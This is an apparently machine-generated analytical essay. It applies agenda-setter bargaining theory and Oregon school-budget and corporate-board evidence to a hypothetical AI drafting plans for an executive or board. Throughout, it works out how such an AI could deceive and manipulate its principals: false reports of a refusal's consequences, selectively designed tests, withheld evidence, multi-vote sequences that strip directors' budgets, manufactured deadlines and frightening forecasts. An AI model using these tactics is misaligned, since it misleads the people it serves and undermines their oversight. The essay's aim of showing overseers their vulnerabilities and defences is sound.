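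The inference works only because the AI also dislikes a low fallback. If the executive's refusal would bring slow deliveries that hurt her but not the AI, the AI would have no more to lose in the bad case than in the good one, so she could not learn from its boldness how slow the deliveries would be.

### When the AI does not know what she wants

So far we have assumed that the AI knows exactly what the executive would approve. *Two-sided uncertainty in the monopoly agenda setter model* (Banks, 1993) studies a setter who doesn't know the voter's preferences and a voter who doesn't know the fallback. It proves that a separating equilibrium exists, in which different fallbacks lead to different proposals, so the voter can work out the fallback from the proposal. The setter proposes less than it would if the voter knew the fallback, and the voter is more likely to accept.

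Another derived example shows the size this effect can have. The AI knows only that the executive's ideal lies between 0 and 60, with every value equally likely. She knows only that the fallback, q, lies between 0 and 40. If she could see q, she would approve a plan x whenever her ideal was above the midpoint between q and x. The AI's expected gain over the fallback would be

$$(x-q)\,\frac{120-x-q}{120}$$

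which is highest at x = 60 for every value of q.

When she cannot see q, she has to infer a value from the plan, which can be written q̂(x). The AI then maximises

$$(x-q)\,\frac{120-x-\hat q(x)}{120}$$

It would like her to infer a low fallback. A modest plan can convince her, because an AI with a better fallback has less to fear from a refusal and would rather hold out for more. In equilibrium her inference has to be correct, so that q̂(x) = q. An AI with the highest fallback, 40, has nothing to gain from moderation and still proposes 60. Solving for the rest gives

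$$(2x-q-60)(120-x-q)^2=8000$$

| True fallback | Plan if she knows the fallback | Chance of approval | Plan if only the AI knows it | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50% | 30.5 | 75% |
| 20 | 60 | 33% | 41.2 | 49% |
| 40 | 60 | 17% | 60 | 17% |

With a fallback of 0, the AI does worse when the executive doesn't know the fallback. Expected expansion is then about 23, compared with 30 when she does. The AI would be better off if it could prove how bad a refusal would be, but it can only ask for less.

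This favours the executive, but the advantage may not last. An AI that has drafted her plans for a year has seen which ones she approves and refuses, so it can estimate her ideal point more and more accurately. Her situation then becomes more like the 1990 model, in which the setter knows what the voter wants.

### Tests that the AI designs

An AI could also offer evidence instead of a bare report. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, the setter chooses a test to run before the vetoer decides, and must disclose the result truthfully. The test can reveal everything, nothing, or anything in between. Both sides know the fallback, but at the outset neither knows the vetoer's ideal point, which is the outcome that would be best for the vetoer.

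An executive can be in this position if the right amount of expansion depends on next year's demand. Suppose the fallback is 40 and her ideal could be anywhere from 0 to 80, with all values equally likely. This rescales one of the paper's examples, in which each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. Without any test, her expected ideal is 40, so she approves nothing above 40.

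The AI's best test reveals only whether her ideal is above about 27. If it is, which has a two-thirds chance, her expected ideal rises to 53 and she approves a plan for 67. If it is not, expansion stays at 40. Average expansion is 58, compared with 55 if a test revealed her ideal exactly to both sides. The coarse test does better for the AI because it mixes cases where she would want only modest growth, or even a cut, with cases where she would want a lot of growth.

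The executive gains nothing from this test, because the AI sets its plan so that, given what she has learned, approving is exactly as good for her as refusing. Full disclosure would have helped her whenever her ideal was above 60, because she would have accepted a plan above 80 but the AI would have stopped at 80, its own ideal.

Partial disclosure helps the AI only if the executive might want to move policy in the opposite direction from the AI and their expected disagreement is large enough. If her ideal were certain to be between 40 and 60, the AI would do best to disclose nothing. She would then approve 60, based on her expected ideal of 50. A test would raise the figure she would approve in some cases and lower it in others, so the average would stay at 60 and the test would only add risk.

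A plain-language summary of *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* compares the best test to an endorsement. An industry group that wants deregulation would seek support from a free-market think tank if legislators were already sympathetic, and from a more centrist one, such as Brookings, if they were sceptical. An AI system could make the same kind of choice if it selected the consultant who reviewed its plan.

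The same reasoning suggests that the AI gains nothing from an honest test of the fallback, although the paper does not consider this case. Suppose the executive is unsure of the fallback and her dissatisfaction grows in proportion to distance. She then approves plans up to 40 plus the distance she expects between 40 and the fallback, and an honest test cannot change that expected distance on average. If the fallback is equally likely to be 15 or 35, she approves 55 when the AI says nothing. With full disclosure, she approves 65 half the time and 45 the other half, which also averages 55. If her dissatisfaction instead grows with the square of the distance, silence is better for the AI because she would approve 58. An AI that offers no study of what a refusal would bring may therefore be acting in its own interest.

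All this requires the AI to commit to a test in advance and report whatever it finds. If the AI already knew the fallback and could say anything, it would want to make the same claim in every case, so it would persuade nobody. The outcome is different again if the AI cannot lie but can withhold evidence. If the fallback were 15, the AI would prove it and obtain 65. An executive who knows that the AI could have proved this should conclude from its silence that the fallback is 35, and approve no more than 45.

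### Cheap information from outside

Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, studies the reverse problem, in which voters know the fallback but are unsure what the setter is proposing. This can happen, for example, with a long ballot initiative that few of them will read. With no other information, they vote on their prior beliefs. The proposal's content cannot affect their votes, so the setter proposes its own ideal point.

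Two kinds of easily obtained information help these voters. If the setter must pay to get a proposal onto the ballot, voters can infer that it differs from the status quo by enough to justify the expense. A voter who is nearly satisfied with the status quo can then safely vote no. A reliable endorser can also tell voters which side of the status quo the proposal is on, so anyone who wants to move the other way can reject it without knowing more.

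Lupia reports laboratory elections that tested the first kind. The option that fully informed voters would have chosen won 22 of 40 elections without any cue (55 per cent), 69 of 80 when entry was costly (86 per cent), and 37 of 40 when everyone had complete information (92.5 per cent).

Voting improved less than these figures suggest. The share of individual votes that matched an informed voter's choice rose only from 67 to 73 per cent with costly entry, compared with 95 per cent under complete information. Lupia also counts an election as a success when the setter stays out. Setters probably stayed out of many elections with costly entry, since those 80 elections produced only 289 votes, while the 40 without a cue produced 246. Much of the gain may therefore have come from setters choosing not to make proposals.

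Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that endorsements can help people who lack detailed information. In November 1988, Lupia surveyed Californians leaving the polls after they had voted on five competing insurance initiatives. Voters who knew where prominent groups stood but could not answer questions about the initiatives' details voted much like voters with similar characteristics who could answer them.

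Here the executive can read the plan but cannot see the fallback. A simple outside signal can still help her. Suppose she thinks the fallback is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40. She would approve up to 60. If a reliable source told her only that a refusal would leave expansion above 25, she would approve at most 47.5. An exact forecast of 35 would lower her limit to 45. The yes-or-no answer therefore lowers her limit by 12.5 points, compared with 15 for the exact forecast.

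Lupia assumes that the endorser has complete information and is perfectly reliable. A plant manager who takes all his figures from the AI's dashboard would not meet that standard. The cue from costly entry may also be weak here, because the executive learns very little from the fact that the AI has proposed a plan if proposing one costs almost nothing. Lupia reports that successful initiative campaigns in California spent an average of $755,000 to qualify for the 1988 ballot, whereas an AI system can draft another plan for very little.

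### Sceptical and trusting executives

The voters in Banks's models draw correct inferences from the setter's behaviour, and a false report achieves nothing against someone who does this consistently. But a trusting executive treats a reported fallback of 15 as she would a real one. The AI can therefore get the same plan approved as if it had worsened operations by 20 points, without the losses from actually doing so. It also has no reason to stop at 15, since an executive who would believe a report of 0 would approve 80.

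Most executives will be somewhere in between, and some trust is reasonable. Suppose the fallback is equally likely to be 15 or 35, and let h be the probability that the AI reports honestly. A dishonest AI always reports 15. When the executive hears 15, the probability that it is true is 1/(2 − h), and the highest plan she approves is

$$45+\frac{20}{2-h}$$

If h is 0, the report is uninformative and she approves 55. If h is 0.9, she approves about 63. Her trust is justified, given how often such systems are honest, but if this system is lying, she ends up 23 points from her ideal when she could have been 5 points away. A good record of honest reports therefore makes a rare false one more useful to the AI.

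The value of an independent forecast also depends on how sceptical the executive is. If she fully trusts the AI's report, the forecast gains her 20 points when the report is false and loses her nothing when it is true. If she is a sceptic who thinks the fallback is equally likely to be worth 15 or 35, the forecast can help or hurt her. She gains 10 points if the true value is 35, because the plan falls from 55 to 45, but loses 10 if it is 15 and the AI learns that she knows it, because the plan then rises to 65. These effects cancel out on average, so she gains only if the AI does not expect the forecast. She can then refuse the plan for 55 when the fallback is worth 35 and approve it when the fallback is worth 15, which gains her 5 points on average.

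A false report also differs from a real deterioration because a refusal would expose it. If the executive refused anyway, she would get 35, learn that the warning was wrong, and have reason to distrust the next one. But if she believes the report, she approves the plan and doesn't find out. Her belief can last for years unless she runs a drill or gets outside evidence. The same can happen when the AI sincerely overestimates the harm of a refusal, because each approval also keeps the AI from seeing the result that would have corrected its forecast.

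## Does the AI gain more when it can keep proposing?

An AI that drafts a company's plans will usually draft another one next month. If the executive approves a plan, it becomes the fallback for the next one, and if she refuses, the AI can propose something else. A single executive who knows what she wants has little reason to worry that the AI will use this to move her far from her ideal in small steps, but the worry can be justified for a board that votes by majority, even if operations never get worse.

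### One executive and a series of plans

The executive's ideal is still 40 and the AI's is 80. With a fallback of 30, she approves a plan for 50. If she refuses a later plan, expansion stays at 50, so she would still accept only plans from 30 to 50, and the AI can't raise expansion above 50 by proposing again.

Small steps would only hurt the AI. If it had opened with a plan for 45, the new fallback would be 5 points from her ideal and she would refuse anything above 45. Every plan she approves is at least as close to 40 as the fallback it replaces, so no series of approvals can move the fallback further from 40. This holds even if she has no foresight and doesn't remember earlier plans.

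Refusals don't change the outcome either, as long as the AI knows her preferences. Duggan and Ma (2017), in *Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games*, cite a result by Primo (2002) that when a single voter can receive unlimited offers from the same setter, the outcome is the same as with one offer. If she refuses 50, the AI proposes 50 again. She cannot get 45 by holding out, and the AI cannot punish her refusal by asking for more.

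Approvals do ratchet upwards if something else changes between plans, as can happen when operations decay or the earlier plan expires. Suppose the plan for 50 pays for temporary sites, and expansion drops to 10 when their leases end a year later. The executive would then approve a plan for 70. If she saw this coming, she would protect herself by refusing the original plan and keeping the fallback of 30.

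A change of executive can have the same effect. A successor whose ideal is 60 will approve a move from 50 to 70. If the next executive's ideal is 40, refusing plans will leave expansion at 70, and the AI has no reason to propose less. One executive who favors more expansion can therefore raise the level for all her successors.

### Three directors and three votes

Now suppose the plans go to a board of three directors, and a plan needs two votes to pass. Each director runs a division with a budget of 30 and cares only about that budget. The AI's plans are biased towards moving the combined 90 into a new expansion project. Each director considers only the immediate result of the current vote and approves any plan that raises their own budget.

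| | Expansion project | Director A | Director B | Director C | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| After the first vote | 28 | 31 | 31 | 0 | A and B |
| After the second vote | 57 | 32 | 0 | 1 | A and C |
| After the third vote | 87 | 0 | 1 | 2 | B and C |

Each director has voted yes twice, and her budget rose each time she did. All three would now like to return to the start, but only the AI can propose it. If directors, like the executive, also approved plans that left them exactly as well off, the AI would not have to give them anything and would take the full 90.

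The AI could not lead a single executive through such a sequence. If she likes the second allocation at least as much as the first and the third at least as much as the second, she likes the third at least as much as the first. Majorities lack this consistency because different pairs of directors form them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) credits McKelvey (1976) with showing that an agenda setter can exploit this to get any outcome from short-sighted voters when the range of possible policies is rich enough.

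An executive deciding alone can make the same mistake if she scores the company on cost, delivery times and reliability, and approves any plan that improves two of the three. The AI can then lead her through the plans in the table, with her three measures in place of the directors. Ranking plans consistently would protect her, but she doesn't do that when she approves plans this way.

### Why foresight does not save the board

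Directors could respond by thinking ahead. Earlier research, which Ali, Bernheim and colleagues review, suggested that this would restrain the setter, but it assumed that the setter had to fix its list of proposals in advance. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues study a setter that writes each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote, as an AI drafting plans would. The setter cannot make binding promises about later proposals. Everyone knows how many votes there will be, and whatever stands after the final vote takes effect.

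The three directors' case can be solved by working backwards. In a final vote, the AI takes the largest budget and gives 1 to each of the other two directors. This assumes everyone knows that, when budgets are equal, the AI takes C's before B's, and B's before A's. If the board refuses the first plan, the AI has two votes left, enough to reach the third row of the table, with 32 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. If the board approves the first plan, the AI reaches the last row, with 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

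B therefore votes for the plan, because she ends with 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. C also votes for it, even though it takes her whole budget for now, because she ends with 2 instead of 1. A votes against it, although it would raise her budget for now. The same comparison of final amounts decides the other two votes, so B and C form the majority in all three. Foresight has changed who votes yes, but the AI still gets 87.

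Ali, Bernheim and colleagues prove a general version. They call a decision manipulable if, for every outcome except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. Given enough rounds, the setter in a manipulable decision gets its favourite outcome, or comes as close to it as it likes, from any initial fallback. Otherwise, there are some fallbacks from which it cannot.

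Decisions about dividing money are manipulable, because the setter can take from one voter and share some of it among the others. When each person wants the outcome as close as possible to her own ideal, decisions on three or more numerical issues are almost always manipulable, but decisions on a single issue usually are not. With a single issue, no majority will move from a point between the median voter's ideal and the setter's to one the setter likes better. So if the board voted only on expansion's share of cash flow, and the median director's ideal was 40, a fallback of 30 would lead to 50 and no further, just as it does with the executive.

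The AI could escape this limit by combining the expansion share with divisional budgets in one plan. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues point out that a setter can gain by adding issues to a proposal, even issues already settled the way it wants.

They also calculate how many rounds are enough when the decision is about dividing something. If a proposal needs q of n votes and q is less than n, the number is

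$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{n-q} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For three directors and a majority of two, this gives three rounds. A board of nine also needs three if five or six votes are enough, but it needs five rounds if seven votes are required and nine if eight are. More generally, n rounds are enough under any rule that gives no single member a veto.

If all nine must agree, the denominator is zero and the result doesn't apply. At each step the setter takes from someone whose vote it doesn't need, but under unanimity it needs every vote. The result also doesn't apply to a sole executive, for whom n and q are both 1.

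An executive's veto protects the whole company only to the extent that she cares about all of it. Suppose A chairs the board and can veto any plan. The AI can still take the budgets of B and C in two votes, and A approves both times because her own budget rises to 32.

### When any decision can be reopened

The setter's success in these examples depends on everyone knowing which vote is last. In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, Diermeier and Fong (2010) reach nearly the opposite conclusion for a setter that can almost always reopen an approved policy.

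In their example, three legislators, one of them the setter, divide ten indivisible dollars. The setter starts with 3, the second legislator with 3 and the third with 4. The setter needs one vote besides his own. If he could make only one proposal, he would take 7, leave the second legislator with 3 and give the third nothing. The second would accept because she loses nothing.

If the setter can reopen the decision, the second legislator refuses a deal that leaves the third with nothing, because the setter could then propose to keep all ten dollars and the third would have no reason to object. She therefore defends the third legislator's share to protect her own. The most the setter can get is $4, with $3 for each of the others. This is less than he would get if he could not reopen the decision, so he would like to commit to not reopening it.

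Letting the AI keep proposing with no known end would also protect the board of three directors. In related work on a finite set of possible policies, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues report that the proposer can then obtain only outcomes that a majority likes at least as much as the original fallback. At least two directors must therefore keep 30 or more, so the AI gets at most 30 of the 90, compared with 87 when there were three votes and a known end.

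Ali, Bernheim and colleagues conclude that a setter never does better with unlimited rounds than with a single proposal, and may do best with several rounds and a deadline. A setter without a deadline might therefore create one, for instance by manufacturing a crisis. Many companies already have a deadline because the annual budget must be final by a certain date. When a simple majority decides how to divide money, three rounds before a known deadline are enough to give the setter this advantage. An AI could draft three plans in an afternoon, so the practical limit is how often the board is willing to vote.

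The mutual protection also depends on how finely money can be divided. Diermeier and Fong say that indivisible units are critical to their main results, but consider the assumption harmless because real programmes have some smallest unit, even if it is only a dollar. But Duggan and Ma argue that fixed units limit the setter's options, and that the gaps between possible divisions matter more when voters are patient. They cite Kalandrakis (2010), where a perfectly divisible dollar allows an equilibrium in which the setter takes everything from the second period onwards. Company budgets can move in very small amounts, so it would be risky for a board to rely on this protection.

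### When a refusal only brings another offer

Duggan and Ma consider a different procedure, in which approval is final. After a refusal, the original fallback stays in place for one period, and then the same setter makes another proposal. This procedure fits a one-off decision, such as selling a division, better than a budget that the board can revise.

Applied to the three directors, one of their examples works as follows. The AI picks two directors at random, offers each of them z, gives the third nothing and puts the rest into the expansion project. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight directors give to the result of the next proposal, so that the fallback in the meantime has weight 1 − δ. A director who refuses keeps 30 for now, and has a two-thirds chance of being among the two the AI picks next time. The lowest offer she will accept satisfies

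$$z=(1-\delta)\,30+\delta\,\tfrac{2}{3}\,z,\qquad\text{so}\qquad z=\frac{90(1-\delta)}{3-2\delta}$$

| Weight on the next proposal, δ | Offer to each of two directors | Expansion project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 75 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 88.2 |

The directors accept less than the fallback would give them because each fears being left out next time. As δ approaches 1, the setter's share approaches 100% under any quota short of unanimity. Operations never get worse, and the board never refuses a plan.

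The weight δ is high when the next proposal arrives soon, because the company spends little time at the fallback. A human team might need a month to prepare a new plan, while an AI could have one ready the next morning. If the board is willing to vote again that quickly, the AI's speed makes the fallback worth less to the directors.

This does not carry over to a sole approver. Duggan and Ma prove that repeated offers change nothing when a single issue is at stake, or when the members with a veto can pass a proposal by themselves. A lone executive meets the second condition however many issues a plan covers. A short calculation shows why. Let u(q) be the value of the fallback to her and V the average value to her of the plans the AI might propose next. She accepts a plan only if it is worth at least (1 − δ)u(q) + δV to her. Since every plan the AI would propose in equilibrium meets this test,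 so does their average:

$$V\ge(1-\delta)\,u(q)+\delta V,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad V\ge u(q)$$

With the board, the average can fall below the fallback because it includes plans that pass despite a director's vote against them. No plan can pass without the executive's approval, so she can let the AI redraft any number of times and at any speed. If a company moves approvals from her to a majority of division heads, the AI gains leverage it did not have before.

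### Holding out when the AI does not know her ideal

The executive has more reason to refuse a plan in the hope of a better one if the AI is unsure what she would accept. In their paper on sequential veto bargaining, Ali and colleagues study a setter that can make any number of offers to an approver whose ideal point it does not know. The fallback is known and stays the same until the approver accepts an offer.

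In a version of their simplest case with new numbers, the fallback is 20 and the executive's ideal is either 40 or 55. If the AI knew which, it would get 60 from her in the first case and 80 in the second. But an executive whose ideal is 55 would much rather have 60, which is 5 points from her ideal, than 80, which is 25 points away. If the AI opens with 80 and would lower its offer to 60 after a refusal, she refuses and waits for 60, as long as little time passes between offers.

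Holding out works here because the AI cannot commit to standing firm. After a refusal, it thinks her ideal is probably 40, in which case the most it can get is 60. Economists know the same problem from sellers who keep lowering their prices because customers know a lower price is coming and wait for it.

The AI has a way round this, which Ali and colleagues call leapfrogging. It opens with a plan for about 30. An executive whose ideal is 40 accepts, since 30 is closer to her ideal than the fallback of 20 is. An executive whose ideal is 55 has no reason to accept, because 30 is as far from her ideal as 80. After a refusal the AI concludes that her ideal is 55, proposes 80 and has no reason to come down. If p is the probability that her ideal is 55, leapfrogging gives the AI more on average than settling for 60 when

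$$30(1-p)+80p>60$$

that is, when p is above 60 per cent. Refusing the modest first plan leads to a more ambitious one, so an executive who refuses in the expectation of a compromise would be disappointed.

When her ideal could lie anywhere in a range, the theory may allow both patterns at once. Suppose the fallback is 20 and her ideal is somewhere between 20 and 80, with values near 50 the most likely. In one equilibrium the AI opens high and compromises so quickly that she gets almost exactly her ideal. In another it first offers to leave expansion at 20, and if she refuses, it comes down from 80 but stops at about 66. (This figure is a new calculation. It assumes that the likelihood of her ideal falls in a straight line on either side of 50, and that the AI values every point equally.)

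| Her ideal | Outcome if the AI knows it | Outcome if the AI compromises | Outcome if the AI leapfrogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | about 40 | 20 |
| 50 | 80 | about 50 | about 66 |

Ali and colleagues attribute the choice between such equilibria to norms, meaning what each side has come to expect of the other. Their theory does not predict which norm would develop between an executive and an AI system. But under either norm, the executive ends up at least as close to her ideal as she would if the AI knew her ideal, apart from a small loss from delay. This advantage lasts only until the AI has learned her ideal from her past decisions.

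A board can have the same advantage under narrower conditions. Ali and colleagues extend their result to a committee that votes by majority on a single issue, where the setter learns whether a proposal passed but not who voted for it. The median member then behaves like a sole approver. To get this protection, a company would have to keep the expansion share separate from divisional budgets and hide individual directors' votes from the AI. Hiding the votes would be difficult if the AI also writes the minutes.

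## Do fallbacks shape decisions in real referendums, laboratories and boardrooms?

Testing whether a worse fallback makes people approve more requires approvers who want much the same thing but face different fallbacks. Oregon's school districts came close in the 1970s, because an old law had given each one a fallback that had little to do with what its residents wanted by then. The evidence from laboratories and boardrooms is less direct, and some of it suggests that setters get less than the model predicts.

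### Oregon's 1916 rule

The fallback in an Oregon school district was the amount it could raise without a vote. Romer and Rosenthal give a simplified formula for it:

$$\text{fallback in year } t=\text{base}\times 1.06^{\,t-1916}$$

The base depended on what the district spent in 1916. By 1971 the formula had multiplied it by about 25, but the fallback was still zero in many districts. Two otherwise similar districts could therefore face very different consequences from a refusal because one had spent more on its schools 55 years earlier.

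*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) summarises the first tests, which Romer, Rosenthal and their co-authors carried out the same year. A model that included the fallback explained school spending significantly better than one in which each district spends what its median voter wants. The setter's leverage was strongest where the fallback was too low to keep the schools open. Residents had reason to take the threat of closure seriously, since some districts that failed to pass a budget closed their schools for several months.

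Ladha and colleagues then studied 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. They adjusted for family income, the cost to a household of each extra dollar per student, and the number of students per family. They estimated that the threshold below which voters expected the schools to close was $211 per student. The average proposed budget was $957 per student. Districts just below the threshold proposed budgets 14.3 per cent larger than districts just above it, though the standard error is compatible with a difference of about 4 to 25 per cent.

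Above the threshold, a fallback 10 per cent higher went with a budget about 1.8 per cent higher. This does not fit Romer and Rosenthal's simple 1978 model, which implies a lower budget as long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants. In their later version, the setter cannot predict who will turn out to vote, and a higher fallback can either raise or lower the budget. Another possible explanation is that districts that spent heavily in 1916 still had residents who cared more about schools than their incomes would suggest. On these estimates, the fallback would have to reach about $434, roughly twice the threshold, before budgets were again as large as those below the threshold.

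For the executive, this suggests that whether a refusal would stop the business matters more than small changes in the fallback. An AI that let operations go from good to mediocre might gain little by it, but it could gain much more if a refusal would leave the company unable to fill orders. This conclusion comes from one state's schools, which sometimes had to close without an approved budget. Other activities may have no such sharp threshold.

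### Voters who misjudged the fallback

The true fallback also included state aid, which averaged $229 per student and did not depend on the vote. Ladha and colleagues' best estimate is that voters overlooked 97.5 per cent of this aid.

Since the average grant alone was more than $211, nearly every district would have been above the threshold if voters had counted the aid. Voters underestimated how much money a refusal would leave, so boards in a substantial number of districts could propose budgets about 14 per cent larger. The aid also raised proposed spending more directly, by about 30 per cent, because boards added it to the local budget instead of reducing taxes.

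This is the closest evidence from outside a laboratory for the problem of an executive who believes the fallback is 15 when it is really 35, but it is indirect. Ladha and colleagues inferred what voters believed from how spending varied with aid, without asking them, so anything else that made boards spend their grants in full would look like ignorance. They also did not find that any superintendent had misled voters. By contrast, Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found that large Oregon districts used state aid to replace local property taxes between 1981 and 1986.

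### What the voters got by refusing

The model with full information predicts no refusals, but in 1971 voters refused the first proposal in 42 of the 111 districts.

| Vote | Districts voting | Districts approving | Average proposal per student | Previous proposal in the same districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 111 | 69 | $957 | |
| Second | 42 | 25 | $973 | $985 |
| Third | 17 | 13 | $949 | $953 |

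The remaining four districts approved a budget on the fourth vote. Voters gained very little by refusing. After a first defeat, boards cut their proposals by an average of $12 per student, or 1.2 per cent. Sixteen of the 42 boards proposed the same budget again, and three asked for slightly more. Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that boards adjusted their proposals to the size of the defeat, although there were few repeat votes to study.

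They suggest two reasons why nearly unchanged budgets later passed. Turnout tended to rise after a defeat, perhaps most among parents who feared a shutdown. In some districts the number of no votes also fell even though turnout rose substantially, so people may have changed their minds as closure came nearer. They cite a Michigan study by Rubinfeld (1977), in which a budget lost, then passed unchanged when more women with school-age children voted.

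Turnout doesn't matter when a lone executive decides, but she may refuse a plan in October and feel differently in December, when the leases are about to lapse and the AI has submitted the same plan again. The setter model leaves out this change of mind by assuming that she weighs the fallback correctly from the start.

There was a limit to how much the boards could propose. Ladha and colleagues estimated that a proposal $50 per student too high would reduce the expected yes vote from 53.5 to 44.6 per cent. Setters could also have different goals. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) examined 544 school districts in New York State and found that large ones behaved more like budget maximisers, while proposals in small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted.

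### Oregon raises the fallback

Before 1987, the fallback in Oregon was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" set it at no less than the previous year's spending in dollars. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used this change to test the setter model again and found that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

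This is stronger evidence than the 1971 comparison in one respect, because lasting differences between districts, such as how much their residents care about schools, cannot explain why the setter's leverage changed when the rule did. Some other change across Oregon in the same years might explain it. But together, the two studies make it hard to believe that the fallback was irrelevant.

A safety net of this kind preserves whatever the setter has already won. In the running example, an AI facing a fallback of 0 gets a plan for 80 approved. If the company then adopts last year's level as the fallback, a refusal leaves expansion at 80, and the executive is no closer to her ideal of 40. If the company had adopted the rule when expansion stood at 40, she would have kept her ideal. Oregon's rule was slightly less rigid because it set the fallback in dollars, and inflation reduced what those dollars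 could buy.

The studies show that a bad fallback helps a setter, but not what setters do when they can make the fallback worse, because no Oregon board could change its own.

### Why people refuse plans that would benefit them

Researchers in the field cannot observe exactly what each voter wants, but in a laboratory they can set participants' preferences by paying each one according to the outcome. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, used this method to test the economist William Niskanen's theory that an agency with the sole power to make proposals can impose its favourite among all the outcomes the legislature prefers to the status quo. They found that control over proposals let participants bargain with the voters, but did not let them impose their favourite outcome.

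In a related experiment, Eavey and Miller arranged the payoffs so that the outcome predicted by standard theory differed from one that gave everyone a reasonable payment. Of the ten three-person committees, eight chose the fairer outcome and two chose the predicted one. Fairness may not be the whole explanation. Salant and Goodstein (1990) proposed that people ignore small differences in payment, so a committee may settle on an outcome even though a majority could do slightly better. Their theory accounts for both outcomes the committees chose.

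Suppose the executive also refuses plans that seem unfair to her. For a fallback below 40, the points that she and the AI gain from a plan between 40 and 80 always add up to the same total. With a fallback of 20, for instance, a plan for 60 gains the AI 40 points and gains her nothing. If she insists on a quarter of the 40, the AI can get only 50. More generally, if she insists on a share s of the joint gain, the AI obtains

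$$x=80-q-s(80-2q)$$

| Fallback | Plan if she accepts anything no worse than the fallback | Plan if she insists on a quarter of the gain | Plan if she insists on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |

An executive who insists on a quarter of the gains does better at every fallback, but the AI still gains half a point for every point the fallback falls. Only an even split would make the fallback irrelevant. To hold out for any share, she must be willing to refuse plans that would leave her better off than the fallback. People do this in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other often refuses small offers, even though both then get nothing. The calculation also assumes that she can compare her gains with the AI's, which would be difficult if she did not know its ideal point.

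In later bargaining experiments, participants could send each other messages. This strengthened the proposer under majority rule, because members used the messages to compete for a place in the winning coalition, but weakened the proposer when everyone had to agree. A lone executive is closer to the unanimity case because no plan passes without her, so telling the AI what she will refuse need not weaken her position. But if she truthfully tells it everything she would accept, she loses the protection of its uncertainty about her ideal plan.

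Some laboratory results fit the theory better. Kormendi and Plott (1982) let one member of a five-person committee make or block proposals. The outcomes were close to the predicted range, which ran from the original majority outcome to that member's ideal. The results show that control over proposals matters, but not that the member took everything available, because an outcome anywhere in the range would fit the prediction.

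In the laboratory elections with costly entry described earlier, voters with complete information almost always chose the option that was better for the median voter. Lupia (1994), in *The effect of information on voting behavior and electoral outcomes*, ran these elections with Caltech undergraduates and put temporary walls between them to prevent unplanned communication, so they could not organise a joint refusal. Each of his four experiments kept the same setter throughout, so only four people played that role. The results are therefore better evidence about how voters choose between two options than about how hard setters bargain.

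*Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control* (Eavey, 1987) tested committees that received proposals through a competitive process. The results suggest that duplicating a bureau's functions is not enough to restore competition. A company that buys a second AI to draft alternative plans therefore can't assume that the two will compete to please the executive.

### One option at a time

Directors resemble the executive more closely than voters do. They meet the person making the proposals, often depend on that person for information, and their company carries on with its current operations if they refuse. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses detailed minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover a year at each company, with a total of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

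Management gave boards more than one option in only 1 per cent of decisions. Boards voted against management 0.9 per cent of the time and only partly supported it another 1.5 per cent. On business matters, they fully or partly rejected 1 per cent of proposals. Oregon's voters refused 38 per cent of first proposals.

A likely reason for the difference is that a chief executive can find out what a few directors will accept before they vote, whereas a superintendent has to guess what thousands of residents will do. An AI that works with one executive every day is closer to the chief executive's position, so it should get few refusals, whether its plans suit her well or are barely acceptable to her.

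The minutes are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities, because Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach did not measure the fallback or the directors' ideal outcomes. The minutes also leave out conversations outside the boardroom unless someone mentioned them at a meeting.

Directors also influenced decisions by asking for more information, which they did on 8 per cent of issues, and by taking some initiative of their own, which they did on 8.1 per cent. In 63 per cent of meetings they did at least one of these things or did not vote in line with the chief executive. During the year studied, four of the 11 companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive, and in at least two cases the board had forced the departure. Chief executives who know the board can remove them have a reason to moderate their proposals. An executive who can reject an AI's plans but cannot replace the AI gives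 it no such reason.

Several episodes show the limits of a board's vote. In one, a company had to find a new strategic partner. The chief executive chose it and told the board, which never formally approved the choice but approved the legal papers two meetings later. An AI with broad operating authority could likewise make the main decision, the choice of partner, before the executive is asked to approve the contract.

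Offering more options might not have helped every board. In another company, advisers and managers disagreed about assumptions that would greatly change the financial reports, and asked the directors to choose between two sets. The directors refused and told the parties to agree on one. They chose only when the dispute had gone on for several months and they could no longer avoid it. Directors who asked for alternatives usually also wanted a clear recommendation from management.

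### When the proposer can make refusal painful

The same minutes include cases in which the person who writes the proposals also runs the company. At two companies, directors thought the annual budget needed substantial cuts. One board demanded a new budget with large cuts and voted against the chief executive's proposal. At the other, the chief executive replied that interfering in the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the budget unchanged.

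The directors had been comparing the second chief executive's budget with a smaller one. After he said this, refusing his budget seemed to involve a conflict with the person running the company. Nothing in the account shows that he would have resigned or let operations suffer, but he got his budget without doing either. An AI could do the same by giving the executive a frightening forecast.

Another chief executive was good at launching projects but less successful at running daily operations. The operational indicators he reported to the board got worse, and then he stopped reporting them. The board acted only after many months. So human operators sometimes withhold evidence about operations from their supervisors. One important difference from the claim about AI is that the decline weakened his position and eventually led to his departure.

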